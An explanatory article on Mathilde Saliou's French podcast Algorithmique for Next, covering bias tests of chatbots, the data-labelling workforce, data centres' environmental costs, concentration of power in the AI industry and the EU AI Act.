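# "Algorithmique": Mathilde Saliou's podcast on AI and society for the French news site Next

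## Mathilde Saliou, Next and the making of the podcast

*Algorithmique* is a French-language podcast about artificial intelligence and its effects on society. The journalist Mathilde Saliou hosted it for Next, a French news site about technology. The podcast's feed now carries a later series by Saliou, *Entre la chaise et le clavier* ("Between the chair and the keyboard"), which covers digital technology more broadly.

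Next used to be called Next INpact, and its forum's address still uses that name. Its sections run from hardware, software and security to law, economics and AI, which suggests that its readers already follow computing fairly closely. The site sells subscriptions and also has a backer, the company moji. In a statement that accompanies its articles and podcast pages, including Saliou's (2026) *ECC #12 : Critiquer le technofascisme et la technocritique avec Irénée Régnauld*, Next says that moji's support secures its finances, leaves it total editorial freedom and spares it any dependence on outside advertisers. Doing without advertisers removes a familiar pressure on a newsroom that reports on technology companies, but it also means that Next's independence depends largely on moji not interfering.

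### Saliou's work before the podcast

Saliou graduated from Sciences Po Paris and worked for The Guardian, the broadcaster RFI, 20 Minutes, Les Inrocks and Next INpact, according to AlgorithmWatch's short biography, *Mathilde Saliou*. Journalismfund.eu's *Mathilde Saliou* also lists Slate France and the television channel Arte. In 2023 Saliou held a fellowship in "algorithmic accountability reporting" at AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making. Saliou wrote an article for AlgorithmWatch about how flawed data architecture makes it harder for transgender people to update their identity online. That kind of harm can come from a decision, perhaps years old, about how a database records a person, even when no sophisticated AI is involved.

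Saliou's book *Technoféminisme*, which Grasset published in February 2023, addresses the same concern. Its subtitle states the central argument, that digital technology makes inequalities worse. Journalismfund.eu describes the book as an analysis of the digital world through "a feminist and inclusive lens".

Saliou returned to the subject on 16 March 2024, in a talk to April, a French association that promotes free software (software that anyone may use, study, change and share). The slides for the talk, *Comment rendre le numérique plus inclusif ?* ("How to make digital technology more inclusive"; Saliou, 2024), open with an invitation to imagine a world seen from the side of half its population, alongside an image by Elea Jeanne Schmitter after Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women*. They then compare two careers, one that starts at €1,600 gross a month and reaches €2,200 by the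 middle, and another that starts at €2,600 and reaches €8,500. Because the gap grows from €1,000 a month to €6,300, it matters a great deal who ends up in which career.

Saliou then questioned the beliefs that digital technology is objective, impartial and neutral. She challenged its objectivity with the programmers' saying "Garbage in, garbage out"; *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of face analysis software; and *Coded Bias*, a documentary by Shalini Kantayya. On impartiality, she cited research by Hanna Wallach (2004) and by Bianca Trinkenreich and colleagues (2021) on women in free and open-source software development. This was a pointed choice, because her audience belonged to the free-software community.

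The remedies came under the headings of education, responsibility and power. Saliou proposed training for individuals, care of the commons (resources that a community shares and maintains, such as free software) for groups, and politics for society as a whole. These are directions more than worked-out proposals, but they show that Saliou sees the problem as one of who builds the systems and who decides about them, as well as bad data.

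### Algorithms, models and training data

An algorithm is a set of steps that a computer follows to turn an input into a result. Computers use algorithms to put a list of names in alphabetical order, for example, or to choose which podcast to suggest to a listener. Saliou asks the audience of the newer series to rate and share episodes because recommendation algorithms take ratings and shares as input.

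A model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written out by a programmer. For example, to build a model that predicts from a photograph whether a face belongs to a woman or a man, developers collect photographs labelled with the right answer. The model makes a prediction, and a training algorithm measures how far it was from the answer, then slightly changes the numbers inside the model to make the next prediction a little better. After very many rounds, the model performs well on faces like those in its training data.

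Suppose now that 90% of the photographs show people from group A and 10% show people from group B. If the model's error rates for the two groups are *a* and *b*, its average error over the training data is

0.9*a* + 0.1*b*.

Lowering *a* by one percentage point improves this average as much as lowering *b* by nine. When the two aims conflict, training will therefore tend to favour group A, although nobody intended it. The model also has fewer examples from group B to learn from.

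*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found a gap of this kind in three commercial systems, which misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study measured the systems' outputs and did not inspect the companies' training data. It is therefore solid evidence against the belief that such software is objective, but only indirect evidence that "garbage in" was the cause.

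Saliou (2026) interviewed the sociologist Clément Le Ludec about the people who prepare training data. The written interview for Next, *Ne pas voir le travail de données nécessaire à l'IA nous arrange*, is separate from the podcast.

### The podcast and its change of name

*Algorithmique* probably began around 2024. The podcast directory Rephonic listed the feed as having started two years earlier, when the newest episode was the eighth of the later series, *Entre la chaise et le clavier*. That episode discusses Australia's age limit for social media, which took effect on 10 December 2025. Next's links to Apple Podcasts and Podcast Addict still contain "next-algorithmique", and Apple's show number is the same under both titles, so Next seems to have renamed the feed and kept its subscribers.

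The directory Rephonic listed 23 episodes when the new series had reached its eighth, so about fifteen were from before. Some of these may be trailers or extras, so *Algorithmique* itself may well have had fewer.

One listener's review on the same page praises the guest speakers and the journalist's handling of the subject, which suggests a programme built around a journalist and invited guests. The later monthly series had been running for well under a year when the review was about a year old, so the review most likely describes *Algorithmique*. The audience seems to have been small but appreciative. The feed averaged 5.0 out of 5 from 80 ratings and stood 212th among technology podcasts on Apple's French chart. Anyone can follow it for free in an ordinary podcast app.

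Neither Rephonic's page nor Next's page for the September 2026 episode lists the guests, episode titles or dates of *Algorithmique*. It is therefore unclear how many guests were researchers or activists, whether an episode defined AI or told its history, and whether any guest discussed loss of control over AI or catastrophic risk.

The later series, *Entre la chaise et le clavier*, is easier to document and is still running. Its twelfth episode appeared on 23 September 2026 and lasts just under 48 minutes. The five episodes below are from this series. They show some of what Saliou went on to cover, but not what guests said on *Algorithmique*.

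| Episode of the later series | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Members of the collective Le Nuage était sous nos pieds | How digital infrastructure affects Marseille and its region |
| 6 | Margot Nguyen Béraud, member of the collective En chair et en os | What the spread of AI does to translators' work |
| 7 | Pierre Kerner, science communicator | Digital tools for explaining science, and a research project discussed with a colleague, Adrien Perrard |
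| 8 | Rosa Maria Bortolotti | How young people use social networks and deal with the difficulties they meet there |
| 12 (23 September 2026) | Irénée Régnauld, sociologist | Who takes part in French debates about technology before the 2027 presidential election |

Of these, only the sixth has AI as its declared main subject, in keeping with the wider scope of the new title.

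## Bias in AI systems and the people who prepare their data

Saliou has written about both discrimination and work for Next, but without an episode list it is unclear whether *Algorithmique* itself dealt with either. In August 2026, Saliou tested three chatbots for racist bias, and the interview with the sociologist Clément Le Ludec followed in October. The two subjects overlap because people choose the training data and very often label it.

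### How bias enters a system

Algorithmic bias means systematically worse or more hostile results for some groups of people than for others, and it can arise even when the programmers aren't prejudiced. *Algorithmes* (2019), a paper from the engineering school Télécom ParisTech (now Télécom Paris), grew out of a meeting in autumn 2018 between the school's researchers and the Abeona Foundation, which supports research on fairness in AI. According to the school, the paper traces bias to cognitive, statistical and economic causes.

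The simplest statistical cause of bias is a shortage of examples from one group, as with the photographs of faces described earlier. Collecting more photographs may well solve that problem, but it does not correct labels that record an unfair judgment.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups applied to a company, and 50 in each group could have done the job well. The managers hired 40 of the able applicants from group A and only 20 from group B. Developers now train a model on those decisions and treat "hired" as if it meant "suitable". If something in the applications reveals the group, such as a school or an address, the model will learn to favor group A. It may even get a perfect score in testing, because the developers compare its predictions with the same managers' decisions. Training it on ten times as many of those managers' decisions would only make it reproduce their preference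 more exactly.

Bias can also enter when every label is correct but the developers have chosen the wrong thing to predict. For example, a benefits office might want to find fraud but only have records of overpayments. Some overpayments come from fraud and others from honest mistakes, and people whose income changes every month probably make more such mistakes than people on a steady salary. If so, an office that uses accurate predictions of overpayments to decide where to send inspectors will disproportionately inspect people with irregular incomes, including those who have been honest.

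Testing can miss such problems if it looks only at the average error rate. Suppose a company tests a model on 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the model errs on 2% of group A (18 people) and 20% of group B (20 people). The overall error rate of 3.8% sounds acceptable, but the rate for group B is ten times that for group A, and group B has more than half of the errors with a tenth of the people. If the developers then halve the errors in group A, the overall rate falls to 2.9%, and the company can announce an improvement although nothing has changed for group B.

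The obvious remedy is to report error rates separately for each group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did in *Gender Shades*. This requires enough people in the smaller group for a precise estimate. With only 100 people, a measured error rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 28%. For group A, the margin is about one percentage point either way.

### Saliou's test of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude

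Error rates are harder to define for a chatbot, because it writes free text and often there is no single right answer. Testers therefore tend to change one word in a question and compare the replies. The comedian Alicia C'est Tout did this in a video posted on 23 August 2026, which went viral in France. She first typed "je suis seule avec un italien" into Google ("I am alone with an Italian man", where "seule" shows that the speaker is a woman). The AI summary above the search results recommended enjoying the Italian charm, but listening to her intuition if she felt unsafe. When she replaced "italien" with "algérien", the summary gave the numbers of the police and the emergency text-message service by its second sentence.

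In *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes*, Saliou (2026) repeated the experiment for Next and extended it to three chatbots and a range of nationalities and ethnic groups. To varying degrees, all three seemed to favour the Western nationalities in the test and disfavour several African ones. All three also presented "gitans", a French word for part of the Roma population, as dangerous from the outset. Saliou attributes this to anti-Roma racism, which is common but little recognised.

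That explanation is plausible. Chatbots learn from huge collections of internet text, and a model will probably reproduce a stereotype that recurs often enough there, even if nobody programmed it to. iGuRu.gr's *Η μεροληψία του Gemini* (2026), a Greek republication of Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026), makes this point and adds that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has repeatedly found Roma to be among the groups in Europe that suffer most discrimination. Still, Saliou's test compared answers without examining the training data, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from old text and how much from the companies' later choices.

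The three chatbots did not all receive quite the same prompt, either. According to iGuRu.gr's report on Saliou's article, only Gemini answered the bare phrase "I am alone with a…", while ChatGPT and Claude needed it rephrased as a direct question. Needing the rephrasing may count in their favour, since a bare phrase gives a chatbot very little reason to suspect danger. The difference in prompts also makes it risky to rank the three on their answers.

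Google had replied to the criticism before the French video appeared. Three days earlier, on 20 August, Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups of People*, had followed up a Reddit user's discovery for the American site Futurism. When they searched for "I'm alone with an African", Google's summary advised users who felt unsafe to lock the door and call the emergency services. Google agreed on X the same day that its results for such searches were not what they should be, and promised improvements. According to iGuRu.gr, the company has also said that answers depend on the exact wording and don't target any particular group. By 26 August, HuffPost found that the same prompts no longer gave the same results, and that Gemini now asked for more context or replied in general terms.

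### How much a small test can prove

A single alarming answer proves that a product can give such an answer to an ordinary user. That is already a serious fault for a company that puts its summaries above the search results. Establishing how often this happens, and to whom, takes much more evidence.

Chance is one reason users can see different biases in the same AI system. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, the information retrieval researcher Mitra (2026) reproduced an Islamophobic answer but got nothing comparable for "christian" or "hindu", while other users reported harmful answers about other religions. Mitra thinks that results almost certainly vary with the place, the time or the user. Google may also be choosing at random from several likely answers instead of always showing the most likely one.

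Suppose a chatbot gives an alarmed answer 30% of the time, whatever nationality the question mentions. Somebody who asks once about an Italian and once about an Algerian will get a calm answer about the Italian and an alarmed one about the Algerian in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of trials. People share the striking pairs and forget the rest, so a viral screenshot is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Repeating the questions makes such a misleading result much less likely. If the tester asks ten times about each nationality, the same chatbot would give ten alarmed answers about the Algerian and none about the Italian in roughly one of every six million trials.

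Tests by different people in different languages help in a similar way. Imperatrice (2026), in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, had tried several models and origins for the French site Numerama the day before Saliou's article. Capoccia (2026), in *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, describes what is probably the most systematic of the quick tests, by the Italian fact-checking site Facta. On 26 and 27 August, Facta tried about 45 nationalities on Google in Italian and got a warning for five: Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian and Albanian. So the Algerian result was repeated in a second language, and after Google had promised improvements.

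Other results differed in Facta's tests. Users had got warnings about Indian and Chinese people in English, but Facta never got one for either in Italian. On religion, Facta found the opposite of what Mitra had found, with a warning for a Christian and none for a Muslim. It also got a warning for "a white person" and none for "a black person". Some users on X used results like these to rebut the charge of racism. These results do count against the idea that Google's summaries always rank groups as a racist would. But they don't make the five warnings about nationality any fairer, and they also show people being treated differently for no good reason.

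Two details in Capoccia's article are clues to the mechanism. The warning had the same wording in all five cases, which suggests a stock message that an earlier step in the system triggers when it estimates that the user is in danger. If so, much of the bias may lie in that estimate and less in how the system writes its answer. When Facta reversed the sexes, with a man alone with a woman, the warnings disappeared for every nationality except Albanian. Giving a woman a helpline number may be useful, but it is a problem that whether she gets one depends on the man's nationality.

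### Whether companies can measure and remove the bias

To some extent, this kind of bias is an engineering problem that companies can measure, correct and measure again. *Algorithmes* already discussed promising statistical and algorithmic corrections in 2019, and Google changed its answers within a week.

The best evidence on both sides comes from *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study in which 23 models wrote short stories in ten languages, including French. Each prompt specified one of 79 characteristics for the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Each model therefore wrote 2,844 stories per language, for a total of about 650,000 across all models and languages. The researchers then recorded which other characteristics the models had given the character unprompted.

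They measured each association by its "lift", which is the share of characters with trait *b* among those with trait *a*, divided by the share with trait *b* among all characters:

lift(*a*, *b*) = P(*b* | *a*) / P(*b*).

For example, if 10% of all characters are poor but 30% of immigrant characters are, the lift is 3. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. A panel of 247 people in the UK then judged which of these associations reinforced harmful stereotypes.

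Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and more capable models did no better. For instance, 12 of the 23 models disproportionately gave Jewish characters jobs in finance. Yet the leading models had nearly perfect scores on older tests of bias. One version of Claude Opus got 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test. A model can learn to pick the unprejudiced answer when it recognises a question about prejudice, and still use stereotypes when it writes a story.

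The harmful associations also varied with the language of the prompt. Roughly half of those a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so a company that tests and corrects its model in English may miss much of what French users see. The quick tests of Google also gave different results in English and Italian.

Le Jeune and colleagues tried two simple corrections. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the harmful associations, but encouraging them to write diverse and inclusive characters made little difference. The engineering reply is therefore right that bias can be reduced and that careful measurement shows which instruction works. It is too optimistic if it means that a good score shows the problem is solved. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026), which connects the study with the Gemini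 affair, likewise concludes that the problem is harder to evaluate, explain and control than it looks.

*StereoTales* has its own weaknesses. Most of its researchers work for Giskard, an AI security company with an interest in finding that models need testing, although it has published the study's code and data for others to check. The people who judged how harmful the stereotypes were all lived in Britain, but some of the stereotypes come from Italy or India, so they may have missed some that local people would have recognised.

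### From the client to the annotator

The British panel was doing a form of data work, which is human work that prepares, labels or checks the data and outputs of AI systems. People also call it annotation or click work, and it usually involves several parties. For example, a start-up may want a model that detects threatening messages. As the client, it collects messages, writes instructions that define "threatening", and sends both to a subcontractor or an online platform. That intermediary divides the job into small tasks, finds annotators and checks their output. The annotators read each message and choose a label. The start-up then receives the labels and trains its model on them. Later it may pay annotators again to check the model's answers.

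Much can be lost between the start-up and the annotators. An annotator who finds the definition of "threatening" unclear may have nobody to ask, since the client who wrote it is two steps away. If three annotators disagree about a message, the subcontractor may use the majority's label. Suppose two of them see a harmless joke, and the third, who belongs to the group the joke is about, sees a threat. The training data will then record a harmless joke, with no trace of the disagreement. In this way, labels can carry judgments that nobody at the start-up made or noticed.

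The chain also affects pay. On platforms that pay by the task, what matters to the worker is how long each task takes and how many the client accepts. Say that a platform pays 3 cents a label and that each label takes 15 seconds. That comes to 240 labels and €7.20 an hour. If the client rejects a third of them because the instructions were ambiguous, the worker earns €4.80 for the same hour. (These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any piecework.)

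Research on French click workers began in earnest with Digital Platform Labor (DiPLab), a project on which Le Ludec worked from 2018 with the sociologists Paola Tubaro and Antonio Casilli. Casilli wrote *En attendant les robots*, an investigation of click work since published in English as *Waiting for Robots: The Hidden Hands of Automation*. He has discussed the subject on many podcasts and broadcasts, including those of France Inter and the International Labour Organization, and argued in a 2024 interview that a truly ethical AI needs a focus on digital labour.

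Saliou (2026), in *Clément Le Ludec*, asked how that research led to Le Ludec's own. Le Ludec explained that the DiPLab team spent a year and a half trying to establish whether click work in France merely topped up people's incomes or was something they needed to live on. Many people in the sample received the RSA, France's minimum-income benefit. For them, Le Ludec argued, even €50 a month from click work is more than a top-up. However, a sample of this kind can't show how common such cases are among all French click workers.

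Researchers already knew that Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform named after a fake chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside, had moved much English-language annotation to India. Hardly anyone had studied where French companies sent theirs. Le Ludec investigated this in his doctoral thesis, focusing on French-speaking Africa, and studied the working conditions of annotators in Madagascar. He also interviewed founders of French technology start-ups. Saliou's interview links to an earlier news brief on Next, which reported that most French click work goes to Madagascar.

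The result is *Les damnés de la donnée* ("The wretched of the data"), a 190-page essay that Raisons d'Agir published on 2 October 2026. Its subtitle refers to the "subalternisation" of AI work, meaning that the industry pushes this work into a subordinate position. Le Ludec objects that companies promote AI with stories of automation that leave out the people who prepare the data. He wants annotators' expertise to be given real value in the development of AI.

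An annotator who has read ten thousand messages knows which definitions don't work and which cases the client never thought of. Calling this "expertise" may surprise readers who think anybody can do click work. A client that pays for this knowledge and gives annotators a way to report problems will probably get better labels, and would hear about the disputed joke before training a model on it. Better conditions for annotators could therefore be one remedy for bias as well as being fairer to the workers, which is perhaps the strongest link between the two halves of Saliou's reporting.

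### Income and automation

Defenders of outsourcing can point out that annotation brings income to people who need it. The DiPLab survey partly supports them, since €50 a month clearly mattered to people on the RSA. A job that pays little by French standards may also compare well with the alternatives in Madagascar. If French companies withdrew the work, the annotators might be the first to suffer.

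Le Ludec can accept all of this, because he is asking for the work to be recognized, not abolished. People can be better off with a job than without it and still have good reason to want a larger share of what it produces. Their need for the money also makes it hard for them to bargain. How much their pay could rise depends partly on the market power of the companies at the top of the chain.

Automation is a more awkward problem for the argument. If models can label data themselves, demand for annotators may shrink before anyone values their expertise. Paying people to read the 650,000 stories in *StereoTales* and note 19 characteristics in each, for example, would have been impractical. Le Jeune and colleagues used three language models instead, which produced up to 12 million labels, while the human panel made about 12,000 judgments.

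The same study also gives reasons to keep people involved. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand because automatic translation tends to flatten cultural differences. When the researchers asked the models to judge how harmful the stereotypes were, the results only partly matched the panel's judgments (the rank correlation was 0.62, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The models judged stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income less harmful than the panel did, and stereotypes about gender more harmful. A company that let models do all the checking would carry those errors into the next round of training.

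So the work left for people will probably be the part that requires judgment, which strengthens Le Ludec's case for treating it as skilled. But there may be far less of it, and annotators who make their living by doing many simple tasks would need another source of income.

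## Environmental costs and the concentration of power

Users rarely see the burden that AI puts on data workers and on the places where companies mine metals, make chips and run data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. Saliou touched on the burden on these places in the fifth episode of her later series, *Entre la chaise et le clavier*, with a collective from Marseille, and discussed politics in the twelfth with the sociologist Irénée Régnauld. It is unclear whether guests on *Algorithmique* had already discussed either subject and, if so, what figures and remedies they gave.

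The collective's name, Le Nuage était sous nos pieds, means "The cloud was under our feet". Submarine cables from Africa, the Middle East and Asia come ashore at Marseille, which makes the city attractive to data centre companies. Residents can be right to worry about a data centre's effect on their grid even if it adds little to the world total. A hypothetical data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would use about 0.88 terawatt-hours (880 million kilowatt-hours). That is less than 0.2% of what the world's data centres use, but as much as about 195,000 homes that use 4,500 kilowatt-hours each.

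### Why estimates of AI's footprint differ

Electricity is only part of data centres' footprint. Kloetzli (2026), in *« Data center bombs »*, an article for the French climate site Bon Pote about a project of that name, also considers minerals, water, greenhouse gases and fine particles. The name is probably modelled on "carbon bombs", campaigners' term for the largest fossil-fuel projects. Before a data centre opens, mining companies extract copper and rarer metals, and chip factories use a lot of electricity and very pure water. Once it opens, its computers draw power and its cooling system may evaporate water. If the power comes from coal or gas, burning the fuel releases carbon dioxide and fine particles, as do the diesel generators that many data centres keep for power cuts.

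Correct estimates of the energy an AI model uses per request can differ because analysts count different stages. In a hypothetical case, a chip uses 0.2 watt-hours to answer one request. Including the rest of the server and the machines kept ready for busy hours brings this to 0.4. Cooling and other equipment in the building add a fifth, for a total of 0.48. If training the model took 50 gigawatt-hours and it answers 500 billion requests before the company replaces it, training adds 0.1 watt-hours per request. The total is then 0.58, almost three times the first figure. If the company replaces the model after only 100 billion requests, the total rises to 0.98.

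Water figures have a similar problem. A power station might take 100 litres from a river and return 98. An analyst who counts withdrawals will record 100 litres, while one who counts consumption will record 2. Some analysts leave out the power station and count only the water the data centre uses.

Reported carbon emissions depend a lot on how companies account for the electricity they buy. A company can run a data centre on a grid that relies on gas, buy certificates from a wind farm elsewhere, and report emissions close to zero. The certificates may help to pay for wind power, but they don't change the local grid's emissions. It is usually worth checking whether a company's figure is based on its contracts or on the power stations that supply it.

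Companies also keep much of the information needed to estimate electricity use to themselves. Outsiders have to work from the number of chips sold and guess how hard they run. Assuming 80% of full power gives an estimate twice as high as assuming 40%.

### Data centres' electricity use to 2030

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, avoids some of these difficulties by estimating the electricity use of all data centres together. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to IEA figures in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The agency expects this to reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That would be growth of roughly 16% a year.

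Both figures cover everything data centres do, including handling email, bank payments, films and company records, and data centres would use a great deal of electricity even if chatbots didn't exist. The IEA attributes about three quarters of the increase, nearly 390 of the extra 515 terawatt-hours, to AI facilities.

The projection could also be too high or too low. The IEA points to delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and to shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. In some places, including Texas and Denmark, planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support, and companies won't build all of them. Adding up the announced projects would therefore give a much higher and probably less accurate figure than the IEA's.

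### Can efficiency solve the problem?

Chips and models keep getting more efficient, which seems at first to count against any forecast of rising consumption. But total use is the energy per request multiplied by the number of requests. If the energy per request halves while requests triple, the total becomes

0.5 × 3 = 1.5

times what it was, a rise of half. For total use to fall, requests would have to less than double. Efficiency can itself encourage growth, because cheaper requests let companies put AI into products where it was previously too expensive.

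This also means that the IEA's forecast could hold even if computing becomes much more efficient. If the energy needed for a given amount of computing fell by 80% between 2025 and 2030, a doubling of electricity use would correspond to ten times as much computing. Some of that computing may be very valuable, but efficiency figures alone aren't enough to predict whether total electricity use will fall.

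Engineering solutions are more promising for reducing water use. The American chip designer Nvidia says that a new technology has largely removed the need for cooling water, and Atlantico's *Nvidia affirme que le problème de la consommation d’eau…* (2026) asks whether it can work on a large scale. The French supercomputer maker Bull already uses a related idea. In the interview *Les supercalculateurs deviennent des monstres*, Bruno Lecointe, who runs its supercomputing, AI and quantum business, explains that Bull cools its systems with water at 45°C.

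Water at 45°C can cool the chips because they are hotter still. The water absorbs their heat, flows through radiators outside, and returns to the chips in a closed circuit. Because 45°C is warmer than the air on almost any day in France, the radiators can release the heat without evaporating water. A system that needed water at 20°C would also need refrigeration or evaporation on a summer afternoon.

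Nvidia's claim is plausible for new data centres designed around a closed circuit. Older buildings can't easily switch, and replacing their equipment early would require more mining and manufacturing. The closed circuit also doesn't reduce the water used by power stations and chip factories. Both companies sell the machines, so measurements from working data centres would be better evidence than their assurances.

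### Using AI to protect the environment

Supporters of AI argue that it can save more energy than it uses. *IA et environnement*, a report to the French Senate by senators Blanc, Havet and Lavarde, notes that the mathematician Cédric Villani, in his 2018 report on AI, already expected it to help people understand ecosystems and better manage energy and other resources. The three senators also expect AI to play a major role in public action on the environment, but they describe efforts to encourage such uses as still very exploratory, several years after Villani's report.

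France's telecoms regulator, Arcep, staged the dispute as a mock trial, in which witnesses and case studies were to test the opportunities and risks. In the booklet for the trial, Arcep (2025) borrows the French title of the film comedy *Airplane!* to ask whether there is "an AI to save the planet". This is a reasonable way to present the question to the public, but a verdict on "AI" as a whole would lump together uses that have very little in common.

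In *Gains potentiels de l'IA en terme d'optimisation énergétique, et consommation d'énergie*, thoasm (2026), a user of the French free-software site LinuxFr, summarised an IEA page on AI and climate change. Under the agency's assumptions, savings from uses such as better logistics could exceed the emissions from building data centres. But thoasm reasonably asked whether those savings depended on so many data centres, or could be pursued sector by sector without also building the capacity to generate cat films.

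Whether AI's environmental benefits justify its impact depends on the use. A model that plans delivery routes or adjusts the heating in an office can be tiny compared with the one behind a chatbot. The fuel a haulier saves with such a model is a good reason to use route planning, but hardly a reason to build a data centre for video generation. But a large general model may help researchers find a better battery material, and work on large models can produce methods and chips that later benefit small ones. Supporters would have a stronger argument if they compared each saving with the environmental impact of the system that produced it, and with what ordinary software could have achieved.

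### What low-carbon French electricity changes

Electricity generation emits less carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in France than in most countries, because nuclear power stations supply most of the country's electricity. A data centre that uses one terawatt-hour a year would cause 30,000 tonnes of emissions on a grid that emits 30 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and 400,000 tonnes on a grid that emits 400 grams. If a company is going to build the data centre anyway, a cleaner grid is the better place for it.

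The effect is less clear if the data centre is an addition. France exports electricity, so a new data centre might use a terawatt-hour that France would otherwise have sold to a neighbour. If the neighbour burns gas instead, at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, European emissions rise by 400,000 tonnes, even though the French grid is as clean as before. This wouldn't happen if France had low-carbon power that nobody else could use, or if the data centre's owner paid for supply that would not otherwise exist. The national average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of one more data centre. It also leaves out the emissions from making the chips, most of which come from factories abroad.

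### How one layer of the AI industry gives power over another

Dependence on foreign factories also raises the issue of concentration of power, which means that a few companies or states control the chips, data centres, models and services of AI. Each of these layers depends on the one before it. Companies install chips in data centres, train and run models there, and reach the public through services such as search engines, phones and office software. A company that controls one layer can often influence the others, particularly if its customers have no other supplier.

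Bull is an example at the hardware level. The company has doubled the capacity of its factory in Angers and builds nearly every machine to order, which takes three months to a year. One of them, Jupiter, can carry out a billion billion operations a second. Bull also develops the technology that links many computers so they work as one, but the main processors come from the United States. Lecointe calls AMD, Nvidia and Intel long-term partners and says sovereignty "doesn't mean being without the others". The aim is to keep critical skills in Europe while also working with European firms that are developing processors.

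This is a sensible answer to anyone who thinks Europe must make everything itself, which would be enormously expensive. But it leaves Bull exposed if an American supplier favours other customers in a shortage, or if the US government restricts exports. Skills in Angers would help Europe adapt over several years, but they wouldn't quickly replace a missing shipment of processors.

Companies that control data centres exercise power more through prices. For example, a French start-up might charge €10 a month for an AI writing tool and pay a cloud company €6 of that for computing and the use of a model. The cloud company might sell a similar tool, also for €10. If it raises its charge to the start-up to €8, the start-up's margin falls from €4 to €2, while the cloud company still pays only the underlying cost of computing for its own tool. The start-up could move elsewhere, but it would have to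 transfer its data, adapt its software and find a supplier that doesn't compete with it.

At the top, the advantage comes from reaching the user first. Since 2011, the Swiss-based researcher Frédéric Kaplan has studied Google's version of this, which he calls "linguistic capitalism". In *Dans le capitalisme des mots*, a review of Kaplan's new book *Dealers de mots* ("Word dealers"), Guillaud (2026) explains how Google first used words to rank web pages and then auctioned them to advertisers. In a simplified auction, one plumber bids €4 a click for "plumber Lyon" and another bids €3. The first wins the advertising slot and pays just over €3 a click. If a third plumber bids €3.80, the price rises to about that, although Google has not improved the word.

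Kaplan thinks that generative AI extends this business much further. Companies have collected what people wrote and now rent them writing tools, which Guillaud calls "linguistic prostheses". The charge of dispossession is a little too strong, since people can still use every word they had before. The worry about dependence is better founded, because if millions of people let the same few models draft their letters, the companies' choices will influence how they express themselves, and the stereotypes that Le Jeune and colleagues measured may carry over into the letters.

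Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit this power. If the start-up replaced the cloud company's model with one of these, a sudden price rise or the withdrawal of a model would matter much less. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed ones, so this is a realistic choice for many products. But the start-up would still need chips and a data centre, and would have to win over customers whose office software already includes a writing tool. It would also depend on the model's developer to release the next version openly. Competition between models may even strengthen the owners of the other layers, because cheaper models increase the demand for computing.

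### French politics and the EU AI Act

The sociologist Régnauld's book *La Sommation technologique* ("The technological ultimatum"), which La Fabrique published in September 2026, maps the people and organisations that Régnauld believes are pushing France towards "technofascism", as well as those who criticise the spread of technology. Saliou's introduction to the twelfth episode is more cautious, leaving open whether a French technofascism exists and whether the critics are up to the task.

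The caution seems right. A company can dominate the chip market without any interest in authoritarian politics. Authoritarian governments also don't need advanced technology to do a lot of harm, because they can use ordinary databases. To justify the word "technofascism", one would need to show that particular people use their control of technology to weaken elections, courts or opponents, or that they finance politicians who do. Mapping who works with whom is a good start, although it is much easier to show that two people are connected than that one influences the other.

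EU law already addresses some of the dangers, most directly in surveillance. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned a short list of practices, including the untargeted collection of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing a terrorist attack. The effect of this ban will depend heavily on how narrowly police and courts read the exceptions.

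The main duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025. Providers must document how they built a model, including its known or estimated energy consumption, and show this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

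The Commission can therefore obtain energy figures that outside analysts have to guess, but the public may not see them because providers don't have to publish this documentation. It also doesn't have to cover water or minerals. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk.

The Act does much less about concentration, since it regulates what companies do with AI and not how much of the market they hold. The start-up whose cloud supplier raised its prices would have to turn to competition law. If it were complaining about its ranking in Google's search results, it could also cite the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than rivals'.
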